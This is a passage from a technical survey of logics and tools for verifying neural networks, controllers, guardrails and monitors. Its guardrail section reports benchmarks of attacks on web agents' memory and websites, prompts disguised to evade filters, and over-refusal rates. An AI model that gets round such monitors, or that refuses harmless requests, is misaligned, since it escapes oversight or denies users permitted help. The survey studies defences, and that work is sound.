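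(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The solver looks for an input that makes all the assertions true. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the constraint holds.

Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output. To state monotonicity, people had to merge two copies of the network into a single file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. In version 2.0, a second declaration marked "equal-to" adds a copy of the network with its own input. A user can then assert that the first input is at most the second and the first output is greater than the second. A similar declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining.

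The assertions contain no quantifiers. A single implicit ∃ applies to all the inputs together, so a negative answer proves a constraint in which every quantifier is ∀. Constraints that mix the two quantifiers do not fit. Suppose a learned safety filter f(s, a) scores each action a in state s and permits the action if the score is at most 0. The filter should always leave the controller at least one permitted action:

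∀s ∃a (f(s, a) ≤ 0)

A counterexample is a state in which every action has a positive score, so checking one candidate state requires examining all the actions. If there are only five actions, five copies of f joined by "or" can replace ∃a, and VNN-LIB can express the result. If the action is a continuous steering angle, this replacement would check only a grid of angles.

Vehicle is a programming language for writing such constraints at a higher level. The user writes the quantifier explicitly, as in "forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x", and can define safeInput in metres even if the network takes rescaled numbers. The car's network takes positions rescaled from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1, so the compiler converts the limit of 3.25 metres to 0.90625. It then produces two solver queries, one for each side of the output bound. Daggitt and colleagues call the difference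 between meaningful quantities and the network's numbers the "embedding gap". Vehicle makes constraints easier to read but does not enlarge the set that solvers can check. If a constraint alternates quantifiers or contains a non-linear expression, the compiler reports an error and identifies where the problem arises.

Vehicle can also export a verified constraint to a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user then proves in the assistant that any function satisfying the constraint keeps the system safe, as in the car argument. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues complete the car proof in four such assistants. In one of them, they also prove the safety of a medical device that changes continuously over time. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies Vehicle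 to a network for drug delivery. Its constraints use clinical quantities and take facts about the patient as parameters, so one specification serves many patients.

All these proofs idealise the network, since solvers often treat it as a function on real numbers, while computers run it with rounded ones. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice of number type explicit. The type "real" in the example above lets the solver ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then be unsound.

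### How large a network can solvers handle?

The annual competition gives the best overall picture of how well tools can check these constraints. In 2026, thirteen tools tried to prove constraints or find counterexamples in 3,373 main-track tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck followed closely with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University created it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple baseline decided 1,551 tasks, so the totals somewhat overstate the tools' ability.

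The tasks included 400 on image classifiers with between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN left only 209 tasks undecided in the whole track, so it must have decided at least 191 of these. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters but accounted for only 18 tasks, some of which allowed a single pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, with models kept to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because vision transformers are difficult to verify. Language models with billions of parameters are far beyond this scale.

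Verification has limits besides size, even for classifiers trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues also report results for such classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.54% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% of the images were both correctly classified and robust when every colour value could change by up to 2/255. Another network of the same design, tested with changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.19% of images correctly, and 35.49% were proven both correct and robust. Even the larger change is barely visible, and a classifier that is right 57% of the time is too inaccurate to use in a car. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

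The verifiers contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such cases. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Pixels and pedestrians

The main objection to these constraints is that their vocabulary is too limited to describe what an image shows. Suppose a safety engineer wants a car to brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead. In the general form, pre(x) would have to be true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can write that condition as inequalities between pixel values. Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled, but it covers only the near neighbours of that image. A pedestrian in a new pose or in different light may be far from every labelled example.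 Daggitt and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that Vehicle is not easy to apply to vision and language for this reason.

One reply is to learn the missing condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network g to recognise stop signs and uses it inside the formula:

∀x (g(x) = "stop sign" → f(x) = "decelerate")

This is a first-order constraint with two function symbols, so a solver can search for counterexamples as before. A proof shows that f brakes whenever g recognises a sign, but not that g recognises every sign. If both networks miss signs half covered by snow, the constraint still holds, but the car does not brake. To avoid such shared errors, the paper recommends training g on different data from f, which should make them rarer but cannot rule them out. Because x ranges over all possible arrays of pixels, the solver may also return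 a patch of noise that g misclassifies as a sign, and such a counterexample reveals little about driving.

Another approach replaces the pixels with a generative model, a network G that produces images from a few meaningful numbers. In one competition benchmark, G takes the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network D estimates the distance from the generated image. The constraint is roughly

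∀d ∀z (d and z in a given range → |D(G(d, z)) − d| ≤ δ)

The quantified variable d is now a distance, the quantity the engineer cares about, and the solver has to search five dimensions instead of thousands. However, the proof covers only images that G can produce. A real camera image may contain rain or a trailer that G never renders. G may also render the vehicle at the wrong distance, in which case D could satisfy the constraint by making the same error.

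The same problem affects text. Another benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. It converts generated paraphrases of each question into lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains these points. The solver then proves that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase that was not generated may lie outside it.

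The approach is therefore most convincing for controllers and dosing systems, where the inputs are already positions, speeds or clinical measurements. For perception, it can prove useful facts about a network near known examples or relative to another learned model, but testing has to establish how those facts relate to real pedestrians. A rule about each pedestrian in an image also needs variables that stand for individual pedestrians, whereas x stands for the whole image, even if the formula includes a perfect pedestrian detector.

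## First-order rules over objects, with weights or probabilities

Take the rule that a car must brake for any pedestrian in its path. First-order logic can state it once for all pedestrians:

∀x (pedestrian(x) ∧ inPath(x) → brake)

Here x stands for an object in the scene, such as a person or a van. A predicate is a statement with gaps that becomes true or false once objects fill them. The predicates "pedestrian" and "inPath" have one gap each. A predicate with two gaps expresses a relation, such as hides(y, x), which means y blocks the car's view of x. "Brake" has no gap, so it is an ordinary label.

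### One copy for each object

Grounding replaces a quantified formula by one copy for each combination of objects. In a scene with objects a, b and c, the braking rule becomes

(pedestrian(a) ∧ inPath(a) → brake) ∧ (pedestrian(b) ∧ inPath(b) → brake) ∧ (pedestrian(c) ∧ inPath(c) → brake)

Expressions such as pedestrian(a), called ground atoms, contain no variables and behave like labels. A rule with k variables over n objects has nᵏ copies. The rule that the car must slow down if any vehicle hides any pedestrian has two variables, so it has 400 copies in a scene with 20 objects. A rule with three variables would have 8,000.

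If the set of objects is fixed and known, PCTL can use the ground atoms as labels and place the three copies above inside P≥0.99(G …). If the number of objects has no upper limit, PCTL fails, as propositional logic does, because each formula contains only finitely many labels and there can always be another pedestrian without one.

The braking rule does not need a quantifier in the logic, because the program that assigns labels can compute a label "pedestrianInPath", which is true if at least one pedestrian is in the path. The constraint is then pedestrianInPath → brake. This works because the rule concerns a single moment, and it fails for rules that must follow the same pedestrian through time.

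### Weights on rules

At least two kinds of uncertainty arise when a car applies this rule. The detector's output may leave it unclear whether a shape is a pedestrian, and the rule itself may have exceptions (a stationary car does not need to brake).

A Markov logic network allows for exceptions by giving each first-order rule a number, called its weight. A world is one way of making every ground atom true or false. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) gives the standard definition of a world's probability:

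P(world) = exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ is the number of its groundings that are true in that world. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With m ground atoms, this sum has 2ᵐ terms.

Suppose the braking rule has weight 1, there are no other rules, and one pedestrian is in the path. The world in which the car brakes has one more true grounding than the world in which it doesn't, so it is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. The probability of braking is 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73. With two pedestrians in the path it is 0.88, and with three it is 0.95. A pedestrian on the pavement has no effect, because the rule's grounding for that pedestrian is true in both worlds.

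A weight is therefore not a probability threshold. A weight of 1 gives the rule a probability below 0.9 for two pedestrians and above 0.9 for three, and adding other rules would change both probabilities. A rule with weight 0 has no influence, but its probability is not 0. With one object, there are three atoms and eight equally probable worlds, and the rule is true in seven of them. Checking a bound like those in PCTL requires computing the probability from the whole network and comparing it with the bound.

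### Probabilities on facts

ProbLog, an extension of the programming language Prolog, attaches probabilities to facts instead. A small program for the braking rule could be:

```
0.7::pedestrian(a).
0.4::pedestrian(b).
inPath(a).
inPath(b).
should_brake :- pedestrian(X), inPath(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the capital X is a variable. To find the probability of a statement, here should_brake, ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all worlds in which the statement follows from the facts and rules. The result is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. The same rule works for any number of objects, since only the list of facts changes.

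Unlike a weight, 0.82 can be compared with a threshold. However, it depends on the two input probabilities being accurate and on the facts being independent, which ProbLog assumes. Without independence, the true value could lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.

ProbLog also allows a probability on a rule, so it too can express exceptions. To answer a query, it typically compiles the ground program into a circuit and performs weighted model counting, as described for propositional constraints.

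### Soft and hard rules

A rule with a finite weight is soft. It makes violations less probable but not impossible, and enough evidence or reward favoring a violation will outweigh it. A hard rule has infinite weight, so every world that violates it has probability 0.

Hard rules fail when they conflict. For example, one rule might require the car to brake for any pedestrian in its path, and another might forbid braking when a truck is close behind. When a pedestrian is in the car's path and a truck is close behind, every world violates one of the rules, so Z is 0 and the network defines no probabilities.

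Soft rules still give an answer when they conflict. If the pedestrian rule has weight 5 and the truck rule weight 2, braking is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as not braking. This ratio depends on the number of objects. With three trucks close behind, in three lanes, the truck rule has three groundings and a total weight of 6, so the car brakes with a probability of only 0.27. When rules have a clear order of importance, stating the order explicitly is safer than relying on the weights to produce it in every scene.

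### Reward repair

Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use soft rules to correct a learned reward function. A trajectory U is a sequence of states and actions, and the learned reward gives it a probability P(U) that grows exponentially with its total reward. A grounded rule φ has the value 1 on a trajectory that satisfies it and 0 on one that violates it. They seek a new distribution Q that stays close to P but makes violations rare.

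Each rule has an importance λ. The penalty of a trajectory is the sum over all groundings of all rules:

v(U) = Σ λ(1 − φ(U))

A trajectory that satisfies everything has penalty 0. The paper measures the distance between the distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(U) ln(Q(U)/P(U)), which is 0 if Q equals P. It asks that every grounding hold with certainty under Q, but permits some slack at a price C per unit. With a separate slack for each grounding, the smallest permitted total is the expected penalty, so the task is to minimise

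Σ Q(U) ln(Q(U)/P(U)) + C Σ Q(U) v(U)

while keeping the sum of all Q(U) equal to 1. Let μ be the Lagrange multiplier for this last condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each Q(U) to zero gives

ln(Q(U)/P(U)) + 1 + C v(U) + μ = 0

so Q(U) is P(U) exp(−C v(U)) times a constant. Ghosh and colleagues print the result without C, which amounts to C = 1:

Q(U) = P(U) · exp(−Σ λ(1 − φ(U))) / Z

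In an example with λ = 3, three trajectories have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last violates a grounding. The formula multiplies 0.2 by e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, which gives 0.010, and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged. The three values sum to Z = 0.810, and dividing by Z gives 0.617, 0.370 and 0.012.

The violating trajectory is now rare because, with λ = 3, breaking one grounding multiplies its odds relative to the compliant trajectories by e⁻³. This factor is the same whatever the starting odds, so λ = 3 does not cap the trajectory's probability at 0.012. If the trajectory had started with probability 0.9, its probability would still be 0.31. Only an infinite λ reduces the odds to zero.

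The rules can be in any logic that assigns a truth value to a single trajectory, and Ghosh and colleagues name propositional, first-order and linear temporal logic. A PCTL formula doesn't fit, since its P operator concerns the distribution over many runs. The groundings of first-order rules should come from all possible trajectories, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest approximating by sampling. A violation too rare to appear in the sample would then go unpenalised.

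Converting Q back into a reward function is also difficult. The formula has the same effect as subtracting v(U) from the total reward of each trajectory. But the paper's reward is a weighted sum of a few features of each state, which may be unable to reproduce that penalty. For example, a rule against changing lanes twice depends on the history, which the current state may not record. The repaired reward is then only an approximation, and someone has to check the resulting policy again.

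The car experiment in the paper avoids all of this. The learned reward has three features, namely the lane, the distance to the nearest unsafe state and whether the car has reached its target, with weights 0.38, 0.29 and 1.21. As described earlier, the resulting policy drives into the van from S1, the cell just behind it. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the smallest change of weights such that

value(S1, change to the left lane) > value(S1, drive forward)

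where the value of an action is the total reward that the car can expect after taking it. The weight of the distance feature rose from 0.29 to 0.39, the other two stayed the same, and the new policy changes lanes in S1.

This repair works, but it provides no evidence about the general formula because it uses no quantified rule, no λ and no distribution over trajectories. A person had already identified the bad action and written an inequality against it. Both the old and the new policy change lanes in the starting cell S0, so the repair should matter only for a car that ends up in S1.

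### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. A shield checks the agent's actions against a safety specification while the agent learns. A traditional shield treats the specification as a hard rule and rejects any action that breaks it.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, compute the probability that an action is safe with a ProbLog program and use it to reweight the policy π:

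π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy in state s. In their example, the policy accelerates with probability 0.5, an obstacle is in front with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. An obstacle is on the left with probability 0.2 and on the right with probability 0.5. The table shows the rest of the calculation, assuming that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash and that the other two actions are safe.

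| Action | Original policy | Probability that the action is safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The probability of a safe action rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the ProbLog program. But the most probable action in the table is still acceleration, which ends in a crash 72% of the time. Training therefore also includes the semantic loss from the propositional methods, −log P(safe), to move the policy itself away from unsafe actions.

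They tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five training runs per setting. With slightly noisy sensors, agents using the method committed 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded agents and 24.5% fewer than agents with a rejecting shield, and they earned slightly more reward than either. In the racing game, agents with the rejecting shield committed 18% more violations than unshielded agents, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected where the grass was but not the car's inertia, so a hard rule based on their readings permitted actions that were already too late.

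A shield that looks further ahead prevents more violations but needs a much larger circuit. In the game Pacman, considering three steps instead of one reduced the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased the size of the compiled circuit from 116 to 8,246. With four steps, the size reached 373,676 and a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid the large circuit by shielding whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The probability that a manoeuvre is safe is the expected product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. For instance, a manoeuvre of ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 is safe with probability of about 0.90. A neural network learns to estimate this product from experience, without a model of the environment.

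In a simulated city where the agent involuntarily repeated its previous action 30% of the time, this reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield. Training the estimator beforehand raised the reduction to 98%, but collecting the training data may itself expose an agent to danger, so 75% is the fairer figure. The simulation is a small grid, and Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors.

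Their program also shows that these shields need little of first-order logic. Under its main rule, an action is in effect unsafe if it leads into a cell occupied by another agent. The variables range over five actions and the neighbouring cells, not over pedestrians. The number of pedestrians makes no difference because the sensors report only whether a cell is occupied. The label "pedestrianInPath" works the same way.

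### Guardrails for language models

A guardrail is a separate component that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or actions. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with classifiers that estimate the probability that a text belongs to categories such as "self-harm" or is "unsafe" in general. It then adds weighted rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe". The score of each world is the probability that the classifiers give it, multiplied by the exponential of the summed weights of the rules it satisfies.

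Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.4, and the rule has weight 2. The world with "self-harm" but not "unsafe" breaks the rule, so its score is just its classifier probability, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The other three worlds satisfy the rule, so their scores are e² ≈ 7.39 times their classifier probabilities. The worlds with "unsafe" then have 68% of the total score, so the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.40 to 0.68.

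On six datasets, R²-Guard achieved an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.869, where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers without rules gave 0.816, so the rules helped. On prompts disguised to evade detection, R²-Guard flagged 98.7% and the classifiers alone flagged 74.7%. However, this second test contained only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

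Kang and Li's rules are weighted propositional rules, although Kang and Li call them first-order. They connect a fixed list of categories and contain no variables for objects. The time needed to compute the exact probability doubles with each added category, so Kang and Li also split the categories into clusters and process them in turn. This took 6% of the inference time and gave about the same accuracy.

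*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies the idea to agents that act on websites. A language model extracts rules from policy documents, and training assigns each a weight. Chen and colleagues keep the weights finite because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and hard rules would block too many harmless actions. They consider it unstable to apply a threshold to the probability of a single world, so the guardrail compares two worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. It allows the action if the probability of the first minus that of the second is at least a chosen ε.

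On its own benchmark of 3,110 samples, ShieldAgent was right in 90.4% of cases when the attack targeted the agent's memory and in 91.7% when it manipulated the website. Its false-alarm rates were 5.6% and 4.0% respectively, compared with 18.1% and 15.0% for a simpler guardrail that asked GPT-4o about each rule and blocked the agent after any reported violation. Treating noisy judgements as hard rules would be expected to cause more false alarms. If each check is wrong only 0.7% of the time, 27 independent checks produce at least one false alarm in 17% of cases. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of soft weights, because ShieldAgent also has specialised tools and classifiers.

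When ShieldAgent supervised a working agent, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, where nearly half of the successful tasks still broke a rule.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog instead of weights. A language model judges statements such as "the user request is harmful", and the relative probabilities of its answering "True" or "False" become the probabilities of ProbLog facts. ProbLog then computes the probability that each rule applies. The guardrail acts if the highest of these probabilities exceeds 0.5. It doesn't use the probability that at least one rule applies, because many low probabilities could combine into a high one. For example, ten independent rules with a probability of 0.1 each would give 0.65.

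| Method | Harmful help given (200 unsafe prompts) | Needless refusals (250 safe prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more harmless requests. Another language model assigned the harmful and harmless labels, so differences of one or two prompts mean little. Still, the separate rules let an engineer see which fact and which rule led to a refusal. Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, but increasing it to 24 changed neither error rate.

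*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for driving models, comes closest to the rule at the start of this section. It grounds rules on the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that a perception system detects. One rule is that the car must slow down or stop if a cyclist is approaching from the front. To determine which constraints are active, GuardAD uses weighted rules over the last four time steps and scores them by their number of true groundings, as in a Markov logic network. If the driving model's proposed action violates an active constraint, the guardrail adds a reminder to the prompt and queries the model again.

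On a collection of real accident scenes, GuardAD reduced the accident rates of three driving models from 64.1% to 35.6%, from 89.3% to 32.5% and from 53.9% to 43.1%. GPT-4o judged from the models' answers whether an accident would have followed, so these are not counts of collisions. The remaining presumed accidents may be partly due to the driving model still choosing the action itself. The rules are also limited to a four-step window, so a pedestrian who disappeared behind a van five steps ago no longer affects them.

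## First-order temporal logic for objects followed through time

A rule that covers the pedestrian behind the van must refer to the same person over any number of steps. First-order temporal logic makes this possible by combining the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" with the operators of LTL. Take the requirement that a perception system keep detecting each pedestrian until that pedestrian leaves the camera's view:

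∀x G(Detected(x) → Detected(x) U Left(x))

Here x stands for a pedestrian, and the predicates Detected and Left can change from step to step. Since ∀x is outside G and U, x refers to the same pedestrian throughout the run. Moving a quantifier can change the meaning. ∃x G Detected(x) means that the system detects one particular pedestrian at every step, whereas G ∃x Detected(x) is also true if the system detects a different pedestrian at each step.

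"Until" requires the pedestrian to leave eventually, so a video that ends with someone still in view violates the formula. Replacing the "until" part with (Detected(x) U Left(x)) ∨ G Detected(x) fixes this. The formula also requires only consistent detection, so a system that misses a pedestrian entirely can still satisfy it.

### Why PCTL's labels do not suffice

Suppose pedestrians a and b are both in view for two frames, and the system detects only a in the first frame and only b in the second. The label "pedestrianDetected" is true in both frames, just as it would be if the system had detected a in both. No PCTL formula over this label can distinguish the two cases, although the system lost a only in the first case.

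For a fixed list of pedestrians, grounding solves the problem, and PCTL can state the requirement for a as

P≥1(G(detected_a → P≥1(detected_a U left_a)))

This works because both bounds are 1. With a bound of 0.99 on the whole run, the inner P operator would discard the probability required to evaluate the outer one, as in the lane-change example.

Grounding fails if new pedestrians can always appear. An engineer could still write a program that remembers everyone in view and sets a label "lostTrack" whenever the system loses track of someone. The constraint would then be G ¬lostTrack, but the requirement that the quantified formula states would appear only in the program's code.

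### What a program can decide

Before using a set of constraints, an engineer wants to know whether any run can satisfy all of them. For first-order temporal logic this question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every formula. According to *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (2014), it is undecidable even for formulas with two variables in which every predicate takes one argument, as Detected(x) does.

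Some smaller fragments are decidable. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) describes the monodic fragment, in which each subformula built with "until" has at most one free variable, meaning a variable that no quantifier inside that subformula binds. The pedestrian formula is monodic, but the rule that a van y, once it hides x, keeps hiding x until x leaves is not, because Hides(y, x) U Left(x) has two free variables. Monodic formulas without equality are decidable if their first-order part is, and *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) gives a new proof of this. The proof uses the fact that predicates with one argument cannot relate objects to each other, so objects that satisfy the same predicates are interchangeable. With Detected and Left, there are only four kinds of pedestrian at any step, and ordinary labels can record which kinds are present.

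Even when the problem is decidable, it can be hard to solve. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) shows that it is ExpSpace-complete for one-variable formulas on finite runs, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Small additions to the language make the problem harder, including descriptions such as "the nearest pedestrian", which can pick out a different person at each step. *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025) proves that one-variable temporal logic with such descriptions is undecidable on infinite runs. On finite runs where objects can join but never drop out, it is decidable, but the computation required can grow faster than any tower of exponentials.

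Checking a finite recorded run is far easier, because it contains only finitely many objects and steps. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, unfolds each temporal safety rule over the run into a quantifier-free formula and passes it to a solver. This is still grounding, but only over objects that have appeared in the run.

Monitoring during the run is harder if the monitor must report a violation as soon as no continuation could satisfy the formula. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, show that a complete monitor would have to solve an undecidable problem, so they build one whose verdicts are correct but not always as early as possible. Rules that refer only to the past avoid this difficulty, because the steps recorded so far determine whether they hold.

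### Logics for perception systems

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not consistently assign them one class and so could not predict their path. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, use this case to argue that measuring accuracy frame by frame is not enough. One of their requirements is that the system assign each new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

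Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) can state this requirement. It describes a video as a sequence of frames, each with a time stamp and a set of objects. Each object has a tracking number, a class and a confidence value. In one recording, object 2 in the frame at 0.04 seconds has class cyclist and confidence 0.57. Quantifiers range over the objects in a frame. A "freeze" operator stores the current time under a name, say t, so a later part of the formula can require an event no later than t + 1 second.

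Hekmatnejad and colleagues illustrate the requirement with six frames from the KITTI driving dataset and the output of SqueezeDet, an object-detection neural network. SqueezeDet classified one object as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, which violates the requirement. A weaker version would require the right class in at least four out of five frames.

TQTL cannot express spatial relations such as overlap or occlusion. Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduce spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which adds operators on regions of the image or of three-dimensional space. STPL can express the requirement that objects do not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one point measured by the laser scanner. It can also express the requirement that the camera is fast enough for each car's box to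 overlap its own earlier position by at least 10% of the area for at least three frames.

These logics evaluate a formula on a single recording, which serves as the model, so a pass applies only to that recording. A formula can compare a detector's confidence with a threshold, but it cannot refer to probabilities of runs because the logics have no counterpart to PCTL's P operator.

Monitoring is PSPACE-hard if formulas can use frozen times freely, so an efficient method for all formulas is unlikely. Hekmatnejad and colleagues restrict their tool to fragments that a program can check in polynomial time. Nested quantifiers add computation, as they do in grounding. The tool checks complete recordings. *PerceMon* (2021) instead monitors perception systems while they run, using a related extension of TQTL with operators on the boxes around objects.

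These tests are attractive because many of them need no correct labels. A road user does not turn from a cyclist into a pedestrian within a tenth of a second, so if the detector reports that change, one of its answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran formulas on the human labels in public driving datasets and found inconsistencies.

However, a detector that consistently labels every cyclist as a pedestrian passes the test. The formulas also depend on the tracking numbers, which usually come from the system under test. If the tracker loses a pedestrian behind a van and assigns a new number when they reappear, the formula treats them as two people. Depending on how Left is defined, this failure can look like a departure followed by an arrival. To test the opening requirement properly, an engineer needs an independent source for Left, such as a simulator.

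### Relational PCTL and lifted model checking

Relational PCTL has probabilities in both the formula and the model. *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (Yang, Raskin and De Raedt, 2021) applies it to MDPs in which a state is a set of facts, such as on(a, b) for "block a is on block b". General rules define the transitions. In the paper's main example, one rule covers every choice of three blocks A, B and C. If nothing lies on A or B, the action move(A, B, C) moves A from C onto B with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing.

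The grammar is the same as PCTL's, except that facts replace labels and may contain variables, and "not" can only appear directly before a fact. A variable in a state formula is read as "there is an object such that". The P operator compares its bound with the highest probability that any policy can achieve. So P≥0.5(F≤10 on(a, b)) means that some policy gets a onto b within ten steps with probability at least 0.5. An upper bound on the probability of a harmful event means that the bound holds under every policy.

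An ordinary model checker must ground such a model first. With 5 blocks there are 501 states, and with 10 there are more than 58 million. Lifted model checking avoids this by reasoning about patterns of facts, starting from the goal and working backwards:

- If on(a, b) already holds, the probability is 1.
- If nothing lies on a or b and one step remains, it is 0.9. This is true whatever a is standing on and however many other blocks there are.
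- In the same situation with two steps left, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, because the policy can try again.
- If another block lies on a and two steps remain, the policy must first move that block aside, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The program stores one entry for each pattern instead of listing the states that match it. If the formula names no blocks, only the heights of the towers matter, and ten blocks can form just 42 combinations of heights. For the ten-step formula above, with a 30-minute limit, the lifted checker handled 15 blocks, or about 6.6 × 10¹³ states. PRISM handled 8 blocks, and STORM, another leading checker, handled 9.

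The problem is undecidable in general when the supply of objects is unlimited. Yang and colleagues prove that it becomes decidable if no state involves more than a fixed number of objects. A street scene could meet this condition, since any number of pedestrians may pass over time but only a limited number fit in the camera's view at once. Checking the ten-step formula took 226 seconds in a world with infinitely many blocks, of which only a limited number are present at any time.

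The language has a surprising limitation for the pedestrian constraint. By the definition that Yang and colleagues give, a variable does not keep its value from one state to the next. The path formula detected(X) U left(X) is true if the system detects some pedestrian at each step until some pedestrian, possibly another one, has left. Only a constant such as a refers to the same object throughout. The formula

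P≤0.01(detected(a) U (¬detected(a) ∧ ¬left(a)))

therefore limits the probability of losing a too early. If the transition rules treat all pedestrians alike, the same result applies to each of the others separately. It does not limit the probability of losing anyone at all. If there are 20 pedestrians and the system loses each independently with probability 0.01, it loses at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

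A change to the model gets around this. Suppose the state also contains a fact seen(X) for each pedestrian whom the system has detected and who has not yet left. Then

P≤0.01(F≤100(seen(X) ∧ ¬detected(X)))

limits the probability that the system loses anyone within 100 steps. The variable now occurs within a single state, so it no longer matters that it cannot carry its value forward. This is the product construction again, but with one remembered fact for each object in view, so the engineer does not need a complete list of pedestrians in advance.

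The step limit also matters because, for formulas without one, the lifted checker stops when its probabilities have almost stopped changing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. The method also loses much of its advantage when objects differ. In a delivery problem where trucks could drive between any two cities, checking took 0.7 seconds. When a road map limited which cities were directly connected, the checker could handle at most 8 cities in 30 minutes. Each road connects two particular cities, so the cities are no longer interchangeable. A detailed model of a real junction would cause the same difficulty.

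All of these tests used planning problems with hand-written probabilities, so they provide no direct evidence about learned models. Relational rules should still suit learning, because a rule for how often the system loses track of a pedestrian has a single probability, which can be estimated from all the pedestrians in the data.

### Rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for instance a function that issues refunds. A natural rule is that the agent must not issue a refund to a customer whose identity it has not verified:

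∀c G(Refund(c) → O Verified(c))

The operator O ("once") means "at some earlier step". For a single customer, PCTL can state the rule without this operator as P≤0(¬verified U refund). PCTL cannot state it for the whole shop only because new customers keep arriving. A monitor can check the rule by keeping a list of verified customers and looking up the customer before each refund.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforce such rules with a system called Agent-C. It translates them into first-order logic with variables for time. "Before calling tool P, the agent must have called tool Q" becomes

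∀t (tool(t) = P → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = Q))

with further conditions on the arguments and results of the calls. In one rule for an online shop, P retrieves an order and Q finds a user by email address, and the user found must own that order.

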